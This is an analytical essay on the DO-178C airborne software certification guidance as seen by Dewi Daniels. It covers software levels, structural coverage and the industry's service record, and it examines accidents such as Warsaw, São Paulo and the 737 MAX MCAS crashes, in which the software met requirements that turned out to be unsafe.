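# Dewi Daniels on the strengths and limits of DO-178C

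## What DO-178C asks for and how practitioners wrote it

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the guidance that aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers normally follow to get the software in a civil aircraft approved. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in December 2011 as the successor to DO-178B of 1992. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. DO-178C does not have the force of law. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, published by the European regulator EASA, allows an applicant to use another means of compliance if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the regulator approves it.

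Dewi Daniels is a British safety-critical software engineer who served on the DO-178C Editorial Committee. The speaker's note to Daniels (2013), *Certification in Civil Aviation*, lists work on the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787. He was then managing director of Verocel Limited, the UK subsidiary of a software verification company, and later became a director of Software Safety Limited. Since 2011 he has argued that the guidance works very well, that nobody has measured why, and that its main limit lies in the requirements it takes as given.

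### Levels and objectives

A system safety assessment determines in advance how strict the approval will be, so the developer does not choose. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), by the computer scientist John Rushby, describes the steps. Engineers consider what would happen if each aircraft function, such as flight control or fuel management, stopped, misbehaved, or operated when nobody had called for it.Plain loss of a function is often the least serious of these. They change the design to remove the worst hazards or reduce their effects, and work down through systems and subsystems until they reach components whose internal design they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for those components and require that they be implemented correctly. Software is one such component, and its level follows from the worst condition that its failure could cause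 or contribute to.

The level determines which objectives apply. An objective is a result the developer must show, such as that the software requirements comply with the system requirements or that the tests cover every requirement. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author must check it. The DO-178B totals below come from Rushby, and the DO-178C totals come from the tables in that standard's Annex A.

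| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives, DO-178B | Objectives, DO-178C | With independence, DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same requirements and differ mainly in who does the checking. The requirements at the lower levels are modest, at least to a practitioner. In *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, Daniels (2024) called Level D "just Software Engineering 101" and thought that even Level C "isn't that hard".

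Regulators want a catastrophic failure condition to have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Level A is the software level for catastrophic conditions, but that doesn't mean Level A software must fail less than once in a billion hours. The number is a limit for each failure condition, and Rushby's derivation of it doesn't assign a failure rate to software. Rushby considers a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. For the fleet to complete its life without any of these 100 conditions occurring, each must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

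The committee wrote in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). Mike Ellims, a contributor to the mailing list, recalled in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (2015) that certification officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told him much the same: the failure-rate figure applies only to hardware, while software has to meet the DO-178 requirements and pass an audit. Rushby calls it a conundrum that the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of a hundred between hazardous and catastrophic conditions, while the objectives only require more evidence that the code is correct. DO-178B contained no argument for why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

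DO-178C does not require developers to work in the order in which it lists its objectives (requirements, design, code, then test), though a developer reading them in sequence may conclude that it does. According to *FTP1051 Alternative Development Approaches* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the user group of the two standards bodies, this waterfall sequence was simply a reasonable way to list the objectives. Applicants may use iterative development, Agile methods or even reverse engineering, but their plans must state the conditions for moving from one activity to the next. In a companion paper on Agile methods, EUROCAE added that the documents "deliberately do not prescribe" a life cycle. Applicants may also replace the suggested activities with others if the regulator agrees. For this reason, Holloway and Graydon (2018) left out nearly all the activities when they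 reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA.

### One requirement from start to finish

A simplified version of one Airbus A320 requirement is to deploy the ground spoilers only when sensors detect weight on both main landing gear struts. Ground spoilers are panels that reduce the wing's lift after touchdown, so that the wheels carry the aircraft's weight and the brakes work effectively. The requirement includes this condition because deploying them in the air would be dangerous.

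The software team receives this as a system requirement and refines it into a high-level software requirement. A program that never deployed the spoilers would satisfy "only when", so the high-level requirement has to be that the software commands deployment when both struts report weight and withholds it in every other case. Reviewers check it for compliance with the system requirement, accuracy, consistency and traceability. From Level C upwards, the team also has to show that its low-level requirements are sound. These are detailed enough to code from. In this example, the software sets the spoiler command to true if the left-weight and right-weight signals are both true, and to false otherwise. The code is then one decision with two conditions, `if left_weight and right_weight`.

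In requirements-based testing, the tester derives each test from the written requirement. The word "both" suggests three.

| Test | Left strut | Right strut | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight | Weight | Spoilers deploy |
| 2 | Weight | No weight | Spoilers stay in |
| 3 | No weight | Weight | Spoilers stay in |

While these tests run, a tool records how much of the code they exercise. This is structural coverage. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that every statement has run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, for which every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC: every condition within a decision must also take both values, and each must change the outcome by itself. (The formal definition includes a further clause, that the tests must use every entry and exit point.)

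The three tests meet the Level A criterion for this decision. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the left strut, and their outcomes differ, so the left condition affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 2 show the same for the right. The fourth combination, no weight on either strut, adds nothing to MC/DC. Test 1 and the fourth combination alone would run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for Levels B and C. But those two tests would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", an error that either Test 2 or Test 3 would catch.

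Now suppose the programmer has added a branch that retracts the spoilers when the pilot advances the throttles, and that no requirement mentions it. Tests written from the requirements never enter the branch, and the tool reports a gap. *MC/DC coverage assumptions* (Ferrell, 2018), a post by a certification consultant, lists possible causes. The tester may have missed a case. The function may be wanted, in which case someone has to write the requirement and then the test. Or the lines may be defensive code, such as the catch-all branch of a switch statement, which needs no requirement. Rushby adds unreachable code to the list, though experience has shown that such code is not always unreachable. A tester who wrote a test just to run the branch would remove the gap from the report but hide the reason for it.

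Structural coverage is a check on existing tests, and it is a mistake to use it as a way of designing tests. George Romanski explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that at Level A his company reruns the requirements-based tests from functional testing to measure coverage. He regards the coverage target as an agreed stopping point, since testing could otherwise go on forever.

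Daniels corrected a related misreading in the 2024 thread. He had written that DO-178C does not require 100% structural coverage through unit tests, which test one small component in isolation. Steve Tockey, a consultant, objected that the annex plainly requires coverage at Levels A, B and C. Daniels agreed that coverage is required, but replied that tests on the target hardware, tests of the integrated software and low-level tests can all contribute to it. He also agreed that some unit tests will invariably be necessary and said he should have written "through unit tests alone", which Tockey accepted.

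Paul Sherwood, of the software company Codethink, raised a harder objection. He argued that code no test covers may still have run, since Linux runs on billions of devices every day, and that full coverage guarantees nothing anyway. Tockey (2024) answered with Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security library that was reportedly introduced in 2012 and went undetected until 2014 despite daily use. The example answers Sherwood's first point well but his second poorly, because any well-formed heartbeat message would have executed the faulty statement, so statement coverage would have passed it. A message with a false length exposes such a fault. Sending one is a robustness test, and DO-178C calls for robustness against the high-level requirements even at Level D. Daniels agreed that statement coverage is a weak criterion. He claimed only that without it, there is code that the developer's tests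 have not executed, "not even once". He had reviewed Arm firmware with 381,512 lines of code and 5,291 lines of tests.

Compliance with DO-178C does not by itself make an aircraft function safe. A team can verify the spoiler software, showing that it meets its requirements, before anyone has validated those requirements by showing that they are the right ones. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) states the goal of the guidance narrowly, as ensuring that software correctly implements the system requirements allocated to it. Holloway and Graydon reached the same view by reconstructing the guidance's argument. Its top-level conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety, which holds only on the assumption that a separate and effective safety process supports the requirements. Software developers also contribute to that process, because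 they must pass any requirements they add during development, known as derived requirements, to the system safety assessors.

Test 2 shows that correctness gives little protection here, because the test passes when the spoilers stay retracted even though the aircraft is rolling along the runway with its weight on one strut. This kind of delay in deploying the spoilers contributed to an A320 running off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993.

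### How the committee wrote it

Daniels describes DO-178B as resting on "the consensus of the avionic software community as it existed in 1992". It drew on the judgement of people who built and approved avionics. Holloway and Graydon date the first edition of DO-178 to 1982 and a revision to 1985; work on DO-178B began in late 1989 and ended in a complete rewrite, with more software levels and the annex tables that summarise the objectives.

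RTCA and EUROCAE set up a joint committee for the next edition in December 2004. It first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011. Daniels (2011), who took part, describes in *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee* how it was organised and the voting rules that decided the content. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the sponsors thought DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence, so they wanted to improve it "without raising the bar" rather than start again. An early directive told members to minimise changes to the existing text. After many procedural discussions, it was replaced by a looser one that allowed the changes current practice needed but kept backward compatibility. Some members wanted to go much further and require safety cases, in which each applicant argues for the safety of its own system. AdaCore's *What is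 DO-178C?* records that the consensus went against them.

Daniels and Tudor call the resulting changes to the core document "minimal". Many corrected flaws in the existing text. For example, DO-178B had said that breaches of partitioning (the barriers that keep software components from interfering with one another) should be "prevented or isolated", which could suggest that a breach was acceptable if it was contained. The committee deleted "or isolated". The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), however, rates most of the changes as moderate, meaning that the basic concepts survive but inspectors have specific new things to evaluate.

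New techniques went into separate supplements so that the core document could stay independent of technology. The three supplements are DO-331 for model-based development, DO-332 for object-oriented technology and DO-333 for formal methods, which use mathematical analysis to establish properties of software. Each adds, modifies or deletes objectives when a developer uses its technique. Another document, DO-330, covers the qualification of software tools.

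The committee also had instructions to write down the reason for every objective. Rushby's discussion of MC/DC shows why this matters. He finds that, besides its obvious purpose of thorough testing, the criterion forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code and exposes unreachable code. An applicant who proposed an alternative method that matched only the obvious purpose would lose the other two benefits without knowing it. Pothon reports that the committee planned to finish the rationale early, when it could have settled arguments over the core text, but that it came too late for that. The rationale did appear in the companion volume DO-248C, but giving a reason for each objective evidently did not always explain why a set of objectives was sufficient. Holloway and Graydon, who worked with both documents, often found no stated reason why a given group of objectives should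 be enough to establish its conclusion, and had to simply assert that it was.

Daniels' 2011 paper compared this process with the one that produced Defence Standard 00-55, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for safety-related software. He thought their very different histories raised general questions: whether a standard should be evidence-based, objective-based or prescriptive; whether it should be aspirational or record a consensus; and whether it should be written by a large team, so that every point of view is heard, or by a small one, so that it is coherent. The questions were topical because the ministry was then reconsidering its system safety standard, 00-56.

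Rushby defines a prescriptive standard as one that mandates or strongly recommends particular methods, and an objective-based standard as one that specifies what the developer has to achieve. The safety case is probably the nearest thing in his account to an evidence-based approach. It can fit an unusual system better than any general standard, and at lower cost, but it lacks the accumulated experience that a committee brings. Rushby's warning example is the Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006, whose safety case an independent review found to be worthless. DO-178C is an objective-based standard developed by consensus in a large committee. Rushby thinks such standards change slowly and may lead to too little scrutiny of a particular system, which could go unnoticed because nobody has written the safety argument down.

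Daniels asked his questions in 2011 without arguing for an answer. By 2014 he was worried about people who wanted to save money by dropping some of DO-178B's objectives. They might be right that some are unnecessary, but no one can tell which ones from the 1992 consensus behind the standard.

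## The airliner service record and the measurements that are missing

Daniels' main evidence that the 1992 consensus was sound is the safety of the aircraft that came after it. He made this claim in his 2014 paper and again with Tudor in 2022, each time with different wording and a larger fleet. He also made it between those dates in a mailing-list message, which the British software engineer Martyn Thomas quoted in order to answer it in *A small taste of what we're up against* (2018).

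| Date | Jets in service | No hull loss in passenger service ascribed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Over 22,000 | "software failure" |
| 26 October 2018 | Over 25,000 | "a software fault" |
| 2022 | 27,012 | Failure of DO-178B/C software to implement its requirements correctly |

Three days after the 2018 message, the first of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. The software involved met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call that a software fault. The short version of Daniels's claim was always broader than the one he could defend. The 2022 wording removes the ambiguity by making a distinction he had already drawn in 2014. Citing a compendium of computer-related airliner incidents kept by Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld, he wrote then that in most of them the software had correctly implemented requirements that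 proved unsafe in some unforeseen situation, and he gave Warsaw as his example.

The claim is also limited to hull losses in passenger service. A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair, so the claim leaves out any event, even a fatal accident, after which the aircraft could fly again. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 31 fatal accidents to large commercial jets between 2016 and 2025, seven of which were not hull losses. "Passenger service" leaves out cargo, ferry, test and military flights. Of the 81 hull losses in the same decade, 26 happened on cargo flights or on ferry, training and similar flights. That total excludes experimental test flights and military operations, which Boeing doesn't count.

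Because Daniels says "ascribed", his claim depends on what investigators conclude. Boeing's summary sorts fatal accidents into categories such as bird strike, fuel and loss of control, but has no category for software, so checking the claim means reading the investigation reports. Judging by the regional tables, the two 737 MAX crashes are in different categories, the first under loss of control in flight and the second under system or component failure. Boeing also omits accidents whose cause is undetermined, so a clean record can change years later. The 2026 edition leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June 2025, and includes EgyptAir Flight 804, lost in 2016, only because an international study group recently reclassified it.

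The fleet figures also overstate the relevant experience. They cover certified jets of all ages, including some in temporary storage and some designed long before DO-178B. One of the hull losses in 2025 was a 46-year-old Boeing 727. Flight hours would be a better measure than the number of aircraft. Boeing gives 78.3 million hours for 2025, but doesn't separate those flown with DO-178B or DO-178C software.

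By the end of 2025 the fleet had grown to 30,660 jets. Boeing lists 36 accidents for that year and six hull losses, three of them on passenger flights: a cabin fire in a parked Airbus, a collision with an army helicopter, and a regional jet that overturned on landing. The one-line descriptions don't mention software, so they are no reason to withdraw the 2022 claim, though the Air India 171 case remains open.

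### Upsets that ended safely

In this record, a flight that nearly crashed counts the same as an uneventful one. When Daniels repeated the claim in July 2020, Ladkin replied in *Correctness by Construction* (2020): "Um, yes, but there could well have been three." He meant a Malaysian Boeing 777 flying out of Perth in 2005 and two Qantas Airbus A330s in 2008, the first near Learmonth in Western Australia. He wrote that luck and piloting skill had saved all three.

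In 2014, Daniels had himself cited the 777 incident, in which the unit that supplies air data and inertial measurements failed and caused an upset. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. In the Learmonth incident, a similar unit on an A330 sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had three such units, but a limitation in the flight control computers' algorithm meant that spikes from just one could produce a nose-down command. If the A330 had crashed, the 2022 claim might still have been true, because the algorithm may have met its requirements. Ladkin's examples weaken the inference from the service record more than they weaken the claim, because if pilots prevented some crashes, the absence of hull losses is evidence about software and crews together.

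Daniels had the same worry. He suspected that aviation had "previously relied less on automation than we have supposed", and cited Colgan Air Flight 3407 and Air France Flight 447 as signs that crews were becoming less able to cope when automation failed. If so, the service record could get worse without any change in the software. He saw a choice between training pilots better, making the automation more reliable and accepting some accidents.

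On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down and lost about 100 feet, which led to a recall of flight control software. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, lists 22 people with minor injuries. According to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces. Boeing's accident list doesn't include the event because neither the injuries nor the damage was serious enough.

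Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) put the number of jets at about 6,000, but the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that only about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each. Airbus' alert to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the vulnerability to one model of computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected, and airlines had to go back to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. The FAA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the structure and end "continued safe flight and landing", the phrase US regulations use to describe a catastrophic failure.

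In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains how a software change could make a computer vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in memory or in the processor. The main defence is redundancy, in which several channels make the same calculation and discard any result that the majority vote rejects. Software can add a second defence. Daniels worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, for which EASA required such protection. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that the software did too little to protect its data, but he says this is a guess.

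The official sources don't settle whether this was a software fault. The NTSB text republished by NTSB Reports refers to "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes a malfunction of the computer as only a possible factor. The investigation was open when Daniels wrote in May. Investigators may never be able to confirm the role of radiation, because a stray neutron leaves no trace, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*. Airbus has established that the computer's vulnerability depended on its software version.

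None of these sources shows whether L104 met its requirements. If the requirements called for protection that the code lacked, this was the kind of failure that Daniels says has never destroyed an airliner in passenger service. If they omitted that protection, the error was in the requirements, as at Warsaw. His claim holds in both cases, because the aircraft landed safely. But an approved update had given flight control computers a potentially catastrophic weakness, and Airbus found it only after an upset in service.

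### Other explanations for the record

Even a perfect record would not show that DO-178B was the cause. In the 2018 exchange, Daniels pointed out that many of the 25,000 jets contained software written in C, a programming language with few built-in safeguards. Thomas replied that avionics is "a very special case". Manufacturers' survival depends on avoiding hull losses, investigators examine every loss in great detail, and designers invest heavily in architectures that can survive the failure of individual systems. These incentives lead firms to go far beyond what the standards require, which Thomas thought made it hard to draw conclusions for other industries.

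His point about architecture bears most directly on software, but voting between channels does not protect against a software defect that all the channels share. Redundancy can explain why a faulty sensor or a flipped bit rarely matters, but it explains the absence of software accidents only where the backup runs different software or none at all.

Rushby thought the record suggested that DO-178B was effective, probably because its content was sound and people applied it diligently. But he also considered safety culture, experience and conservatism important. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most have done it for a long time, so they can be expected to follow the purpose of the guidance as well as its letter. Airbus and Boeing work closely with their suppliers. Passenger aircraft resemble one another, and major innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, which gives a slow committee time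 to keep up. In the 2014 paper, Daniels quotes Rushby on these outside factors and on his worry that outsourcing is weakening some of them. A new supplier could meet every objective on paper but lack the habits that helped make the objectives effective.

These explanations overlap with Daniels' own. Accident investigations feed into later standards, and the people who wrote DO-178B came from the culture that Rushby describes. To separate the effects, we would have to compare these airliners with ones that similar firms built to a different software standard, but few exist because applicants normally follow this one. Daniels and Tudor nevertheless conclude from nearly 30 years of service that meeting the objectives "has been sufficient". They are replying to Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers who complained in 1993 that approving avionics software without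 a confirmed figure for its dependability fell far short of the assurance needed. Their conclusion fairly describes what has happened in this industry, with these manufacturers and pilots, but the record isn't enough to establish that the objectives would be sufficient elsewhere or that all of them are necessary.

### What a measurement would require

In 2014 Daniels was more puzzled by the record than his later paper suggests. He called it "a comforting and surprising result" and said there was no public evidence of how many defects remain in Level A software, whether the five levels produce different results, or whether any individual objective has an effect. He contrasted this with the car industry, where researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had obtained detailed figures from manufacturers in the late 1980s. They reported that lean production took half as much human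 effort in the factory as mass production.

The closest thing to such figures in his paper comes from a 2003 article by Andy German on static analysis of the avionics software in the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport. Static analysis examines code without running it. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. This is less surprising given that the two levels have nearly the same objectives. Comparing Level A with Level D would be a much better test of whether the levels work.

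The choice of language seemed to matter more. C did worst, with consistently high anomaly rates, and SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, did best, with one anomaly per 250 lines. Even at that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain 400 anomalies, though an anomaly may never affect a flight. Daniels accepted that Level A software is "far from defect-free". Yet in 2018 he said that no airliner had been lost to a software fault, even though many carry software written in C. Most of the extra anomalies in C code may be harmless, or other safeguards may contain their effects, but hull losses are too rare to show which.

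Daniels thought the ideal study would compare the service histories of software developed to different levels, but doubted that industry would release the data or even had it. So he proposed an experiment on existing open-source software, such as OpenSSL or the testing framework CUnit. One team would verify the program to Level D. A second would verify it to Level C, then do the additional work for Level B, and finally for Level A. At each stage the researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent.

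This would give a cost for each additional defect found, which a manager choosing between levels would want to know. But if different teams worked at Levels D and C, the people could account for a difference in results. The number of defects found also wouldn't show how many remain, unless the researchers planted some in advance or already knew of some. (A version of OpenSSL from before the Heartbleed repair would contain one known defect.) The experiment would also test only half of the guidance. DO-178C applies from the first plans onwards, and some of its benefit may come from programmers making fewer mistakes because they work from reviewed requirements. A team checking finished open-source code would probably have to write the requirements afterwards.

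Daniels and Tudor later described a trial that used planted errors to compare verification methods, but it did not test the DO-178C levels. In 2018 a manufacturing research group at Warwick University put 48 errors into the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Three people looked for them independently, one by manual review, one with a commercial design-checking tool and one with a formal-methods tool from D-RisQ, Tudor's company. All three found all 48. The D-RisQ tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and was 60 to 80% faster. The trial is useful evidence about the time verification takes, but because every method found every planted error, it provides little evidence about which would miss fewer errors in harder material.

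Without better measurements, Daniels' warning about cutting costs is hard to rebut. An objective that looks redundant may be one of the reasons for the good service record, and a company that drops it might see no ill effects for years because software-related hull losses are so rare. The first clear sign of a mistake could be an accident. Rushby's and Thomas's explanations don't make dropping an objective any safer, since they don't identify one that the industry could do without.

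The weakness of the warning is that it applies equally to every objective, including any that achieve nothing. Manufacturers pay to meet those objectives too, and could spend the money on something else. By 2022 Daniels and Tudor were calling requirements engineering "the weak link" in avionics software and wanted the effort to go there.

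## Accidents in which the software met its requirements

Daniels and Tudor regard requirements as the weak link because in four accidents the software seems to have done exactly what its requirements specified. DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so if one of them is unsafe, careful verification makes it more certain that the aircraft will behave unsafely.

### Two Airbus overruns

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Its ground spoilers deployed late, and so did its thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. Neither could deploy until both main landing gear struts registered weight.

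On 17 July 2007, another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. The crew knew that one thrust reverser was out of service, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. According to Daniels and Tudor, neither reverser could deploy unless both levers were at idle or reverse. A tester checking that requirement would have set one lever to reverse and the other forward, expected the reversers to stay shut, and recorded a pass.

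Daniels and Tudor call the requirement a contributing factor in each accident. Both requirements sensibly guarded against a spoiler or reverser deploying at a dangerous moment. They relied on signals that normally indicate that the aircraft is on the ground or that the pilot wants to stop, but nobody had allowed for a landing in which those signals were different.

In these two accidents, the software withheld something that would have helped the crew. On the 737 MAX, the software repeatedly moved a control surface that the crews were trying to move back.

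### How MCAS put two aircraft into a dive

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward to keep them clear of the ground. Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, explain that in wind tunnel tests the new aircraft tended to pitch up at high angles of attack. Daniels (2020), in a mailing-list message, *FAA chief '100% confident' of 737 MAX safety as flights to resume*, cites the regulation he understood to be at issue, which requires, among other things, that the control column never become so light that a pilot could easily overstress the airframe by accident. Boeing could not find an aerodynamic solution that worked, so it turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

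*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account of MCAS's design. MCAS originally activated only when both the G-force and the angle of attack were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near the stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Daniels points out that Boeing also removed the G-force condition, so a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger the system. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.

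When the sensor works, the measured angle of attack falls after MCAS lowers the nose, and the condition for activation no longer holds. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, the condition still holds and MCAS trims the nose down again. The pilots could trim back, but this reset MCAS and allowed it to make another full movement. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, and nothing limited the total until the stabiliser reached full nose-down. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two activations made the control column too heavy to move if the pilot did not counter them.

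Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair company had miscalibrated it. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming back, then handed control to the first officer shortly before the aircraft dived into the sea. A different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the electric trim, and they landed safely. Their captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

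On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also cut the power, following the procedure that Boeing had reissued after the first crash. By then the stabiliser was at 2.3 on a scale where level flight is about 5 and full nose-down is 0. At more than 300 knots, the aerodynamic forces made it impossible to turn the manual trim wheel. The crew appear to have switched the electric trim back on. MCAS then activated again and moved the stabiliser to 1. The aircraft crashed 23 seconds later, killing all 157 people on board.

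Daniels once wrote in a message that a pilot can recover from a faulty angle-of-attack sensor "very easily", and that these aircraft were fitted with the sensors only to drive MCAS. His later article with Hampton contradicts the second statement. The sensors also supply data to the airspeed, altitude and stall-warning systems, so both crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and false alerts. The message's main point is more convincing, namely that neither accident would have happened without MCAS, or if its authority had been limited as Boeing had intended.

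### How Boeing arrived at Level C

Daniels (2020) analysed the crashes in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* for a safety symposium in York that February. In a message that July, he summarised his diagnosis as two mistakes by Boeing. It had classified MCAS at Level C because it believed the system's authority was limited, and it had never simulated a failure of the sensor.

Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as Major, the category that leads to Level C, because 0.6 degrees of trim had caused no serious handling difficulty in a simulator and it expected pilots to recognise the malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, which they already knew how to stop. When Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, it did no further simulator testing of the hazard, because it considered the low-speed hazards less serious. Daniels thinks Boeing failed to realise that repeated activations gave MCAS unlimited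 authority. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) also expresses bafflement at this, and argues that unlimited authority should have meant a rating of Hazardous.

A higher software level would not have been enough by itself, since the extra objectives would have produced stronger evidence that the code met the same unsafe requirement. Level C did more harm by reducing the analysis of the system around the software. Hampton and Daniels explain that it did not require a detailed study of the effects of individual component failures, so Boeing did not examine how a bad sensor would affect the other systems that used it.

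Ladkin replied that the classification was "a little more subtle than that". He quoted a report by the US transport department's inspector general, Department of Transportation OIG (2020), which showed that Boeing had identified a more serious hazard and then downgraded it. Boeing assumed that an average pilot would react to an unwanted activation within four seconds, and rated that case Hazardous. If the pilot took more than ten seconds, the result would be catastrophic. Boeing then reduced the Hazardous rating to Major by applying a "statistical credit", on the grounds that a typical flight was unlikely to be outside normal flight conditions.

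The credit had a large effect on the design. Ladkin reports Clive Leyman's point that, for a hazardous event, the rules allow reliance on a single component only if it fails less than about once in 10⁷ hours. Angle-of-attack sensors on the Boeing 747 last about 90,000 hours on average, a failure rate of roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is about a hundred times too high. For a Major condition the limit is 10⁻⁵, which one sensor almost meets. These figures are rough, since they come from another aircraft and not every failed sensor reads high. Still, they show why a second sensor could look necessary under a hazardous rating and optional under a Major one.

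The ten-second case came from Boeing's own simulator. According to the House committee, in 2012 one pilot, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the condition catastrophic. The engineer who reported this asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, since not all pilots would react quickly enough. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it had told the FAA. Level C therefore relied on pilots responding promptly, which Boeing had reason to doubt. As far as Ladkin knew, no rule required a manufacturer to reconsider the level after such a result.

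Daniels understood in 2020 that Boeing had validated the requirement by applying 2.5 degrees of trim in the simulator and checking that the pilot could counteract it. His article with Hampton gives the figure as 0.6 degrees. In both accounts, the test began with a fixed amount of trim and a working sensor, so pilots never experienced the repeated activations or the false alerts. The NTSB also criticised Boeing for not evaluating how the combination of alerts might affect a crew's choice of procedure.

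### Whether more testing would have helped

Olwen Morgan, another contributor to the mailing list, suggested that repeated tests or stress tests of the MCAS software might have revealed the problem. Daniels disagreed, because the software met its requirement to trim the nose down by a set amount whenever the angle of attack passed a limit. If a tester had held the input high and run the program ten times, it would have commanded trim ten times, as required. Tom Ferrell, the certification consultant, similarly argued that the danger arose from how the sensor, the pilot and the aircraft behaved together, and that testing the software in isolation was unlikely to expose it.

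Morgan's test could still have led somebody to question repeated commands, but Boeing's engineers did question them, and this did not prevent the accidents. Daniels had written that they "do not appear to have considered" repeated activation, but the House report, published two months later, showed that they had. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. When an engineer asked what would happen with faulty sensor data, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either accident. Another wrote that a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, but did not think this was a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the FAA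 that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation "no worse than" a single one.

Whether the software met its requirements also depends on which requirements are meant. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, quotes two of Boeing's design requirements from the House report. MCAS must not have an objectionable interaction with the piloting of the aircraft, and it must not interfere with recovery from a dive. The committee's staff concluded that MCAS did not meet its design requirements. Appicharla infers that Boeing made mistakes in verification as well as in the requirements. Daniels' claim was about the detailed rule that the programmers implemented, and he knew of no evidence that the software had broken it. On this evidence, Boeing had sound aims for MCAS but wrote a detailed rule that did not achieve them.

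Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, examine the opposite hypothesis, that flaws in software engineering played a critical part. They describe four possible process flaws, but they were outsiders reasoning from public statements, and their list does not establish that any of the flaws occurred.

### The FAA and Boeing's management

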